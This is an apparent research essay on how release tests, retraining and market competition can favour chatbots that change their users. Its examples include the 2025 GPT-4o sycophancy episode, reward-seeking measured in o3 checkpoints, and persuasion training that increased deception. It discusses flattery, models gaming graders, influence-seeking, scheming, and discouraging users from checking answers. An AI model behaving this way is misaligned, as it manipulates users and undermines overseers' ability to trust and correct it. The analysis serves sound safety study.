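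A test that counts how often people come back depends even more on later behaviour, because a return may reflect all of a user's earlier experience with the version. People return to a chatbot because it is useful, but also out of habit or attachment. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told The New York Times that the company pays attention to returns because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but the return rate alone can't show whether people came back for that reason.

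A behaviour that changes users can also make them more likely to return. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who had used a sycophantic AI were less likely to say they should apologise or change their behaviour. They were also more likely to think they were right and to say they would use the AI again. Stated intentions to return are weaker evidence than actual returns, but the result suggests that the correlation in the breeder's equation could well be positive for flattery.

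### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o is an unusually well-documented example of a release decision that relied on users' responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that engineers created many versions of the update, each with a slightly different recipe. The company chose the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried them on some of its users.

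According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

Because the first round of tests measured other things, users' responses decided only among a handful of candidates. The best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of a hundred. Choosing from fewer candidates weakens the selection for influence, unless the earlier tests also favoured influential candidates.

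The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of the user also made the flattery worse. So training had probably made the model more flattering before the A/B test began.

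None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but some people who tried the model themselves had doubts. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and too lavish in its praise. The published accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to users' responses than to the testers' doubts.

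OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

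OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. This looks like a case of hitchhiking, in which users got a flattering model because it was also better at other things.

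The episode shows that a company can choose a model because of how users respond to it, even when its own experts have doubts. It doesn't show that HH won by changing its users, who may have enjoyed the flattery from the first day and returned for more. Evidence of such a change would be that HH's lead in how often users returned grew during the test, or that HH's users and GG's users rated identical answers differently at the end. OpenAI hasn't published data on either.

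OpenAI's diagnosis points to the opposite problem. In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. On this view, HH resembled clickbait in that its benefits came early and its drawbacks came later. The reported lead in daily returns fits this explanation less well, though people may return daily for a while to something they eventually tire of.

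OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. If these checks work, they will make OpenAI less likely to release a flattering model. But a test for sycophancy may not detect a model that changes users in some other way, such as by making them less likely to check its answers.

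### Users who missed the warmer version

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt as if they had lost a friend. In October, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and customers got a choice of personalities, including a friendly one. The same month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

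This sequel bears more directly on whether influencing users can bring an advantage in later versions. Users who have stopped checking answers are easier for any later version to please, so plain retraining gives the remark no advantage. But users who have grown attached to a warm tone reward only later versions that are also warm, so their attachment favors the trait that caused it.

Suppose people new to a chatbot split evenly between a warm and a cool candidate, while 60% of those who have used a warm version prefer the warm one. If 80% of the people in an A/B test have used the warm version and the rest are new, the warm candidate wins by 58% to 42%. If the earlier version had been cool and had led its users to prefer the cool candidate just as strongly, the cool candidate would win by the same margin. Such habits help whichever tone came first to survive, but they don't by themselves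 make models increasingly warm.

The complaints about GPT-5 are consistent with this mechanism but don't establish it. Many people may simply like a warm tone, whether or not they have used GPT-4o. Offering a choice of personalities is also different from making the warm one the default. OpenAI could compare people who started with GPT-5 to people who switched from GPT-4o. If only those who switched wanted more warmth, using GPT-4o probably created that preference.

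### Habits, and models that aim to be selected

The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published in December 2025, also helps to work out what kind of model such decisions favour. For each pattern inside a model, we ask how far the actions it leads to cause that same pattern to influence the model's behaviour after deployment. The actions can do this by earning reward during training or by making the developer more likely to release the model.

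Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several kinds of motivation that could do well under such selection. A model may have narrow habits and drives that happen to score well. It may be a reward-seeker, which aims at high reward in the current episode, or an influence-seeker, which aims to keep its influence on how the AI behaves, even if that means getting less reward. Or it may be a schemer, which wants to be selected only because that serves some long-term goal. All of these models may behave alike in training.

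In the example of the remark about checking, they come apart:

| Kind of model | Does it make the remark? | Result of the 28-day test against a rival that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Has a habit of making the remark | Yes, whatever the consequences | Wins by 1.3 points |
| Aims at a high rating for the current answer | No, because the remark lowers that rating | Draws, because it behaves like the rival |
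| Aims to be released | Yes, if it expects the remark to pay off before the test ends | Wins by 1.3 points |

The release test can't show whether a model makes the remark out of habit or in pursuit of the aim. But if making the remark helps a model do well in a company's test, habit is the simpler explanation, because it doesn't require the model to know that there is a test, how long it lasts or how users will change.

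Redwood Research thinks training might nevertheless make some candidates aim to be released, and that developers' own checks could then favor them. In one such check, an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated environment. A reward-seeker would probably give itself the maximum reward, while an influence-seeker would behave well to be released.

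Suppose that 80% of candidates have the motivations their developers intended, 15% are reward-seekers and 5% are influence-seekers. If the test catches nine in ten reward-seekers and no other candidates, the share of candidates with unintended motivations falls from 20% to 7.5%, but about three quarters of those are influence-seekers. An honest test also works only if the model believes the offer, and Redwood Research warns that training against the test may teach a reward-seeker not to believe the offer.

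Mallen and Shlegeris discuss this kind of developer iteration as a correction to their basic model, in which the developer trains an AI once and then deploys it. Testing and retraining often favour different behaviour from the original training. This can help the developer, because an AI with unintended motivations then has to satisfy two different standards.

If a chatbot keeps training after its release, as in continual learning, selection has no single end point, so we have to ask which patterns have influence at a particular time. The timing matters because, according to Redwood Research, influence-seekers generally care about influence over roughly the period of selection, while schemers may care about decades. A model that aims to win a four-week test has no reason to cause changes in users that take a year. If the company decides every month whether to keep the model, slower changes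 become worthwhile too.

Mallen has since written that the model also leaves out how an AI's motivations might change as it reflects on them, which could matter more than selection.

### Evidence that models track their graders

Most of the evidence on such aims concerns reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will be rewarded and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates this from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through actions its designers didn't intend. A reward-seeking model may behave as intended, as when it decides not to cheat on a test because the grader would probably notice. A model can also reward hack without any concept of reward, as a simple game-playing agent does when it drives a boat in circles to collect points. The broken tool calls that Cursor's Composer learned to make were reward hacking, but they could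 have been a habit that involved no reasoning about reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants. The study came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI, and used this procedure:

1. The researchers wrote two sets of synthetic documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other stated the reverse.
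2. They trained a copy of the same model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise, and compared how often each copy broke it.

They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

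The gap between the two copies matters more than the individual percentages, because both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general. In a broader comparison that used coding style instead of honesty, later checkpoints also sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anything it read in the documents.

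The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. The difference might come from the model, the amount of training or the kinds of tasks.

Variety in how versions are judged may affect which traits are selected. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough diversity can make it dominant even if it was very rare at first. This is probably because a habit earns reward only in the situations it fits, while working out what the grader wants can help everywhere. If the toy model is right, a company that judges every release by the same few measures is more likely to favour habits that suit those measures than to favour a general aim of being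 selected. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

Højmark and colleagues count evaluations and monitors during deployment as graders too, so their definition could include a release test. But a model that does what its grader currently rewards isn't necessarily trying to change the grader. If the grader is the user rating the current answer, such a model would leave out the remark about checking. It would have a reason to change users only if it believed their later behaviour counted.

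Researchers could test this with the same method. They could train one copy of a model on documents stating that the company releases whichever version brings the most users back after a month, and another on documents stating that it releases the most accurate version. They could then check whether the first copy did more to make simulated users dependent on it.

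## Several providers retraining on the same users

Many people use more than one chatbot, so the ratings one provider collects can depend on its rivals' models as well as its own. A rival may attract some of the provider's users, which changes who gives the ratings. The rival may also change what a given user wants. Most research on users who choose among providers covers only the first effect.

### Stable equilibria and Nash equilibria

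With n providers, provider i draws its data from a distribution map Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ), which depends on every deployed model. Its performative risk becomes

PRᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ) = average of ℓ(z; θᵢ) over data z from Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ)

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of equilibrium in this setting:

- In a performatively stable equilibrium, each provider's model has the lowest possible loss on the data that the provider currently receives.
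- In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can lower its performative risk by changing only its own model, counting how the change would affect its data.

Providers that simply retrain leave out the steering term, so they can settle only at a stable equilibrium. To reach a Nash equilibrium, each provider has to include its own steering term. In both kinds of equilibrium, providers ignore how their models affect their rivals' data.

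The earlier chatbot whose longer explanations divide its users shows the difference. Suppose two chatbots now share the same users, who respond to the average number of sentences of explanation that the two add. Users want one sentence plus half of that average, and the standard deviation of what they want is also half of it. With half the squared gap as the loss, the results are:

| | Sentences each chatbot adds | Loss of each |
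|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | 2 | 0.50 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| Best joint choice | 1 | 0.25 |

A single provider that accounted for its effect on these users would add one sentence. With two providers, each has only half the influence on what users want but is still penalized in full for giving its own users less than they want, so it adds more. In general, the Nash equilibrium with n providers is 2 − 1/n sentences. With ten providers it is 1.9, close to the stable equilibrium. In this example, the providers change what users want, and no user switches providers.

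### When several providers' retraining converges

A single provider's retraining converges if εβ/γ (sensitivity times smoothness, divided by strong convexity) is below 1. Narang and colleagues proved a similar condition for several providers. If each provider's loss depends on its rivals only through the data, retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium whenever

ρ = √[(ε₁β₁/γ₁)² + … + (εₙβₙ/γₙ)²] < 1

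Here εᵢ measures how far provider i's data can move when any of the providers change their models. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by at most ρ.

Whether more providers make retraining less stable depends on how their influences combine. If users respond to the average of two chatbots, as above, but the spread of users' wishes is fixed, ρ is 0.5, the same as for one chatbot. If instead each sentence that either chatbot adds raises the amount users want by half a sentence, users want 1 + 0.5(θ₁ + θ₂) sentences, and ρ is 1. If both chatbots start at zero, each chatbot's successive versions then add 1, 2, 3, 4 and more sentences without limit, although either chatbot alone would have settled at 2.

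The same researchers compared the two equilibria in a simulated ride-share market, based on data from Uber and Lyft in Boston. Two companies set prices at 11 locations, and a higher price reduced a company's own demand and increased its rival's. The researchers assumed, as a rule of thumb, that a 50% price rise cuts demand by 75%. Each company's loss was its negative revenue plus a small penalty on large price changes. By this measure, the Nash equilibrium achieved about 90% of the best joint result and the stable equilibrium about 83%.

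They also found that when one company ignored how either company's prices affected demand, its rival earned more than at the Nash equilibrium. This was probably because the first company charged too much and lost customers to its rival. When a company accounted for the effect of its own prices but not its rival's, both earned less than at the Nash equilibrium.

In this simulation, customers' tastes stay the same, and they decide only whether to travel and with which company. Accounting for such effects mostly means setting a sensible price. On a recommendation platform, the same calculation could favour changing people's preferences. Narang and colleagues suggest that a government could restrict platforms from making their predictions easier in this way.

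### Instability with many learners

In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study learners that all predict the same outcome and whose predictions push that outcome in the opposite direction. Traffic forecasts can work like this, because drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a delay.

Suppose a road would have a 10-minute delay if no app predicted one, and each minute of delay that an app predicts shortens the actual delay by half a minute. Every day, each app closes a tenth of the gap between its prediction and the actual delay. If 10 apps make the same prediction, each update reduces their distance from the stable prediction, the one that matches the delay it produces, by 60%. With 40 apps correcting in the same direction at once, they overshoot, and the distance grows by 10% a day.

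Piliouras and Yu analyse a bounded version of this problem, in which each learner spreads a fixed total weight over several features and shifts weight towards the features that reduce its error. The learners converge if their learning rates are small enough for the given amount of influence. But for any fixed learning rate, the dynamics can become chaotic once the learners' combined influence is large enough, even with only two features. They prove Li–Yorke chaos, which means there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. Tiny differences at the start can therefore make later versions unpredictable.

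This can happen with a single very influential learner, or with many cautious ones, provided each new one adds influence. If a new traffic app only takes drivers from existing apps, the apps' combined influence may not grow.

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in this setting, under certain conditions, the stable equilibrium, the Nash equilibrium and the point with the lowest total loss are all the same. No learner could do better at that point by taking its own influence into account, so the instability does not arise because learners gain from steering the outcome.

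A more general guarantee holds if providers can randomise over their past versions. Farina and Perdomo show that their result on mixtures of versions also holds for many learners whose models jointly shape the data, however people respond. This is consistent with the chaos result, which concerns the current versions rather than a mixture of past ones.

### Users who choose their provider

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models users who move to whichever provider serves them better. Users are divided into groups, and each group splits its time among the providers. The groups can also stand for types of task. If one language model is better at creative writing and another at homework questions, each may receive more and more of the prompts it already handles well.

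A group's own data never change in this model, so providers affect who their users are but not what anyone wants. In each round, groups shift their time towards providers with a lower loss for them, and each provider updates its model to reduce the loss on its current users. Let βᵢ be group i's share of the population, αᵢⱼ the share of its time that it spends with provider j, and Rᵢ(θⱼ) its average loss there. The total loss is then

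sum over all groups i and providers j of βᵢ αᵢⱼ Rᵢ(θⱼ)

Dean and colleagues proved that this total never rises. When users move, the models stay fixed and no group's average loss rises. When providers retrain, the users stay put and no provider's average loss rises. The total can be written as a weighted sum of either the groups' losses or the providers' losses, so neither step can increase it. A single group's or provider's loss can still rise over a full round.

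With a single provider, myopic retraining can be much worse for minorities. A group that the provider serves badly may leave, and the provider then has even less data to learn how to serve it. With several providers, the group may find one that suits it better.

Apart from some fragile exceptions, the only stable outcomes are segmented, with each group using one provider exclusively. In a simulation with census data from California, six racial groups chose among three providers that predicted commuting times. The groups started by dividing their time almost equally among the providers and ended up segmented.

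The process resembles k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts data points into clusters by alternately assigning each point to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. Like k-means, it can settle on an arrangement that isn't the best one. Suppose 45% of users want no explanation, 45% want one sentence and 10% want five, and the loss for each user is the squared difference between the number of sentences they want and the number they get. In the best arrangement, one chatbot adds half a sentence for the first two groups and another adds five for the third, for an average loss of 0.225. In another stable arrangement, one chatbot adds nothing for the first group and the other adds about 1.7 sentences for the last two. The average loss is then 1.31, nearly six times as high, and most of it falls on the smallest group.

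Adding providers generally lowers the total loss. If one provider splits into two copies and at least one of its groups was not getting the best possible model, a small disturbance leads to a lower total loss. Dean and colleagues simulated such splits with 50 groups, increasing the number of providers from two to 50. The total loss fell as providers joined, but some groups ended up worse off.

### The specialisation trap

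Serving its current users well can leave a provider with a model that is useless for everyone else. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) analyse this in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* with a user-choice rule that includes loyalty. Each user has a favourite provider, for instance out of habit, and goes to it with probability τ whatever its quality. Otherwise, the user picks the provider whose model has the lowest loss for them. The chosen provider then takes a gradient step on that user's data.

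The researchers used a potential function, a single quantity that the updates tend to reduce, to prove that this process converges. The quantity is the sum of all providers' losses on the users they see. When a model changes slightly, the only users who switch are those for whom two providers were almost equally good, so their switching moves losses from one provider to another without noticeably changing the sum.

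The steering term is therefore zero for the sum. It can be nonzero for a single provider, because a model that repels hard-to-serve users lowers its provider's total loss and raises a rival's. The gradient steps in this process do not account for that gain.

Their main theorem says that, for τ of at least one half, a provider can end up with an arbitrarily high loss on the whole population even though a model with a low loss exists. (One step of the proof requires τ to be strictly above one half.)

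A small example with two chatbots has the same structure as the one in the proof. Suppose 10% of users want 11 sentences of explanation and prefer provider 1, and the other 90% want one sentence and prefer provider 2. The loss is again the squared gap, and τ is 0.6. Both chatbots start with two sentences, the best single choice for the whole population. At first they are equally good for everyone, so users who aren't following their loyalty split evenly. If both providers retrain fully on the latest data, the versions are:

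| Version | Provider 1 adds | Provider 2 adds | Provider 1's loss on the whole population | Average loss that users experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 4.9 |
| 3 and later | 11 | 1 | 90 | 0 |

Loyalty gives provider 1 more than its share of users who want long answers, so its version 2 gives longer answers. From then on, everyone who wants long answers chooses provider 1, and everyone else chooses provider 2. Provider 1's final loss on the whole population is ten times the lowest possible. If only 1% of users wanted long answers, it would be a hundred times.

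Yet every user in this example gets exactly the answer they want. Provider 1 would perform poorly only for people it never serves. That would matter if provider 2 shut down, or if someone used provider 1's excellent ratings to predict how it would do with new users.

When τ is below one half, there may be several outcomes, and the starting point determines which one retraining reaches. In the same example with τ = 0.4, suppose provider 1 starts with one sentence and provider 2 with 11, so each suits the other's loyal users. Retraining then settles at about 1.7 and 2.4 sentences. Both models do nearly as well on the whole population as the best single model, with losses of 9.1 and 9.2. But users experience an average loss of 8.9 instead of zero, because each chatbot compromises between its loyal users and those who came for its quality. A low loss on the whole population therefore doesn't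 mean that users are well served.

### Experiments with simulated loyalty

Narang, Dean and colleagues tested the process on three datasets:

- MovieLens has film ratings from 69,474 people, and five providers predicted their ratings.
- Census data cover 38,221 people in Alabama, and five providers predicted whether each person had a job.
- Amazon reviews come from nine product categories, and nine providers predicted whether each review was positive.

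The researchers had no data on which providers people really preferred, so they grouped similar people in the first two datasets and gave each group a different favourite provider. For the Amazon dataset, they assigned one provider to each category.

With τ = 0.3, some providers in all three datasets did badly on the whole population. In one set of runs, the worst provider on the census task was right about 47% of the time, worse than a coin toss, while a model trained on everybody's data was right about 79% of the time. On MovieLens, the worst provider's squared error was above 5.6, compared with about 2.95 for the model trained on everybody. So the trap can occur even when loyalty is weaker than the theorem assumes. Small neural networks showed the same pattern on the census data.

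### Learning from rivals' models

A provider can escape the trap by finding out how rivals' models respond to the people it doesn't serve. Narang, Dean and colleagues call this probing. The provider collects inputs that represent the whole population, such as prompts from public forums, and records other providers' answers to them. It then trains on a mix of its own users' data and these answers, which get weight p.

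Probing rivals' models works only if their answers are good, and the provider may not know which rivals to ask. If most rivals' models are good for the whole population, it can take the median of their answers. If there is a known market leader, it can copy that one. If every rival is specialised, it can ask each user's favourite provider. This requires knowing which provider each user prefers, but it doesn't require any model to be good for everyone. Some developers of language models already train on other companies' outputs. Stanford, for example, trained Alpaca on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

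With probing, the process still converges, to a point where the provider's loss on the whole population is at most roughly proportional to

(1 + 1/p)ε + B

where ε now stands for the lowest possible loss on the whole population and B limits the error of the borrowed answers. The bound assumes suitable regularisation (a small penalty on large parameters) and enough probes.

In an experiment with τ = 0.7, one provider queried each person's favourite provider. The querying provider's accuracy on the census task rose from about 60% to 78% as p increased from 0 to 0.8, and its squared error on MovieLens fell from about 6.2 to 3.5. On the census data, 50 to 100 probes produced most of the improvement. The improvement persisted when some queries went to the wrong provider and when two providers probed at once.

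These figures measure performance on the whole population, and they may improve while a provider's actual users get worse answers. In the two-chatbot example, probing with p = 0.8 would shorten provider 1's answers from 11 sentences to 3 and reduce its loss on the whole population from 90 to 10. But its own users would still want 11 sentences, so their loss would rise from 0 to 64. They would stay because provider 2 is even worse for them. The trade-off arises because this chatbot has to give everyone the same amount of explanation. A model that can recognise what each person wants could improve for new users with much less harm to its existing ones.

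A provider that probes a rival's chatbot and trains on its answers can also copy the ways it influences users. For example, if the rival's chatbot often tells users that checking answers is hardly worth the trouble, the provider's model may learn to say the same, even though the provider had never rewarded this behaviour and its own users had never encountered it.

### Sorted users and changed users

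Both models of user choice keep people's wants fixed, and the 2026 model also keeps their loyalties fixed. In real markets, people may become loyal to a chatbot because they have got used to its style.

Providers can't use their ordinary data to tell these possibilities apart. In the two-chatbot example, some users want 11 sentences and others want one, whatever they have received before. Suppose instead that the first group wants 5.5 sentences plus half of what its chatbot adds, and the second wants 0.5 plus half of what its chatbot adds. Once the groups have separated, retraining still leads to 11 sentences and one. The final models, data and losses are the same as before, but in this case the providers have doubled the difference between what the two groups want, from 5 sentences to 10.

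An experiment could distinguish the two cases by moving some of provider 1's users to provider 2 for long enough to adapt. They would still want 11 sentences if their wants were fixed, but would come to want 6 if their wants depended on what they received with a weight of one half. In both cases, each provider's loss was zero before the move, so neither had gained any accuracy by changing its users.

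## Whether competition strengthens or weakens selection for influence

If people use several chatbots, a provider that makes its users easier to please also benefits its rivals. But providers also compete to keep their users, and a model that changes people may be better at keeping them.

### Sharing the gain with rivals

Suppose a chatbot discourages a user from checking its answers. Its provider loses 0.3 points of approval today, but the user's approval later rises by a total of 1 point across all the chatbots they rate. These figures are invented for illustration.

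A provider without rivals receives the full point, for a net gain of 0.7. If there are four equal providers, and the user moves freely among them and is equally easy for each to please, the provider receives only 0.25, for a net loss of 0.05.

Some effects don't carry over to rivals, such as an attachment to one chatbot's manner. If a fifth of the effect is tied to the provider in this way, it keeps that 0.2 and gets a quarter of the remaining 0.8. It recovers 0.4 in total, so influence pays again. In general, a provider recovers

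s + (1 − s)m

where s is the tied share of the effect and m is the provider's share of the user's later ratings.

| | Provider recovers | Net result for provider | Gain for each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rivals | 1 | 0.7 | – |
| Four providers, nothing tied | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Four providers, a fifth tied | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Four providers, half tied | 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.125 |

With a fifth tied, the provider does better than if it had left the user alone, so its own release tests could favour the remark about checking. But each rival gains twice as much, so the rivals grow faster if providers grow or shrink according to their approval. The provider gains more than they do only if the tied part alone is worth more than the approval it loses by making the remark, which here requires s to be above 0.3.

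If all four providers discouraged checking, each would end up 0.7 ahead, even with nothing tied. No provider gains by doing this on its own, so it doesn't happen. Users are therefore protected only as long as the providers fail to coordinate, and the research on pricing showed that learning algorithms sometimes coordinate without anyone intending it.

Hardt and colleagues also found that competition limits influence, but for a different reason. They proved that two firms whose services are perfect substitutes have no performative power, so neither can gain by steering people. The result resembles Bertrand competition, where two sellers of identical goods are enough to drive profits to zero. People have no reason to tolerate steering when they can freely switch to an identical service. This argument applies to influence that people notice and dislike, but is weaker for flattery, which may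 be what they want from the service.

### The market as an outer loop

Market competition selects among providers much as population-based training selects among models. Providers whose models keep their users survive, earn more and collect more data for the next version, while those that lose users may close.

Small differences in how well providers keep their users can add up. Suppose two providers start with half the users each. Every month, 10% of the first provider's users move to the second, and 5% of the second's move to the first. The second provider's share approaches two thirds, which would give it twice as much feedback as its rival. Competition favors the provider that loses fewer users, whether they stay because its answers are better or because they have become dependent on it.

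Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated a market in which models' market share did not match their quality. Ten simulated users asked seven language models factual questions. Each user chose a model based on past experience, with a little random exploration, and updated their preferences only on whether the answer was correct. One model joined halfway through.

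Qwen3 was the most accurate model, and a market share proportional to its benchmark score would have been 29%. In the second half, it received 58% of the questions if it had been available from the start and 36% if it joined late, so it did much better when users already had experience with it. Late entry made little difference for DeepSeek V3.2, which received about 12% either way. There were only ten users, so chance may explain part of these differences. No model could change what users counted as a good answer.

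The market is a slow outer loop in which a handful of large providers compete and their shares change over months. It spreads a habit only if the successful provider keeps it in later versions or rivals copy it. The market probably has more effect through the decisions companies make in anticipation of it. When OpenAI chose the GPT-4o update partly by how often people returned to ChatGPT, it judged its own candidates by something the market also rewards, long before any provider could have gone out of business.

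### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

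GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Training went as follows:

1. The model wrote two messages from the same source text, with some reasoning before each.
2. Each member of the audience commented on both messages and chose one.
3. The researchers trained the model to imitate the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning behind it.

This method is called rejection fine-tuning. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' messages with the source texts and flagged false or misleading claims. With text feedback, the results were:

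| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

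Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The researchers also looked for populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across both training methods, problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons.

Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. For Llama's sales pitches, the 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more flagged pitches among 1,024. The paper's summary pairs this rise with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. With text feedback, the method that produced the 14% rise, sales rose by 5.9 percentage points.

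The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, populism and misrepresentation in sales still rose by nearly a fifth on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. So the gain in persuasiveness carried over to humans, though the test doesn't show that the false claims caused it.

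The experiment tests whether models learn to win an audience now, not whether they learn to change it for the benefit of later versions. The simulated people had fixed biographies, and their earlier reading didn't affect their later choices. Each message was rewarded immediately, so even strictly myopic training can teach this kind of deception. Training with a longer horizon might discourage it, as with clickbait, and El and Zou suggest that real users could penalize invented claims.

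The choices used in training were also between two messages from the same model, not between rival providers, so a monopolist who trained on the same choices would get the same model. Competition matters here because it gives companies a stronger reason to train for persuasion.

### When competition serves users

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which competition makes up for misaligned providers. In one example, a doctor consults AI models about treatments, and each model's provider favours one manufacturer's drugs. None of the models shares the doctor's aims, but if every manufacturer has a model in the market, the models' biases cancel out on average.

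The main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' aims matches the user's aims to within an error ε. In one version of the theory, the user evaluates all the models and then uses only the best one. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium the user does at least as well as with a perfectly aligned model, minus 2ε. With ε at zero, the argument is:

1. Suppose the user does worse than with a perfectly aligned model. Any provider could then win the user by offering that aligned model.
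2. In equilibrium, no provider gains from doing so. Each provider therefore likes the decisions the user would then make no better than the current ones, and the same holds for any weighted average of the providers' aims.
3. One of these averages matches the user's own aims, so the user wouldn't benefit from the aligned model either. This contradicts the first step.

In this theory, providers care about what the user decides, even when the user consults a rival, but not about being chosen or getting good ratings. This assumption fits a drug manufacturer better than a company that depends on subscriptions and feedback. The providers' biases also have to differ. If every provider prefers users who don't check answers, no weighting of their aims cancels that preference, however many such providers there are.

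The theory also makes the strong assumptions that users have fixed preferences, know how useful each model would be to them, and choose the best one. A model that changed what its users approve of would also change the standard they use to choose. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylized and acknowledge that it relies on users making optimal use of what they learn.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users with different aims. A similar guarantee holds for every user if providers can offer each user a different model. This also requires the providers' interests in different users to be separable, and some weighted combination of their interests in each user to match that user's aims.

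If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail. Suppose two users would both benefit from the same information. Provider 1 gains 1 point if the first user learns it and 3 points if the second user doesn't. Provider 2's interests are the reverse. With a single public model, a provider that revealed the information would gain 1 point and lose 3, so neither reveals it. With personalized models, provider 1 informs the first user and provider 2 informs the second. Both users benefit, but each provider gets 1 point instead of 3.

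Personalization may also make influence more profitable. Hardt and colleagues found that a firm's ability to personalize increases its performative power. A chatbot that remembers its user is harder to replace, too. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study of people who use several AI models, one participant kept using Gemini for hobbies because teaching another model about them would take too much effort. Such reluctance to switch would raise the tied share s in the shared-gain calculation.

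Competition for market share can make users worse off even when nobody influences them. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) analyses platforms that choose models to attract users with fixed tastes. In one example, two platforms offer different models, and average user welfare is 0.85. Then a new model that is good enough for everyone becomes available, so both platforms switch to it. Average welfare falls to 0.84 because some users lose the model that suited them best.

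### How far providers share their users

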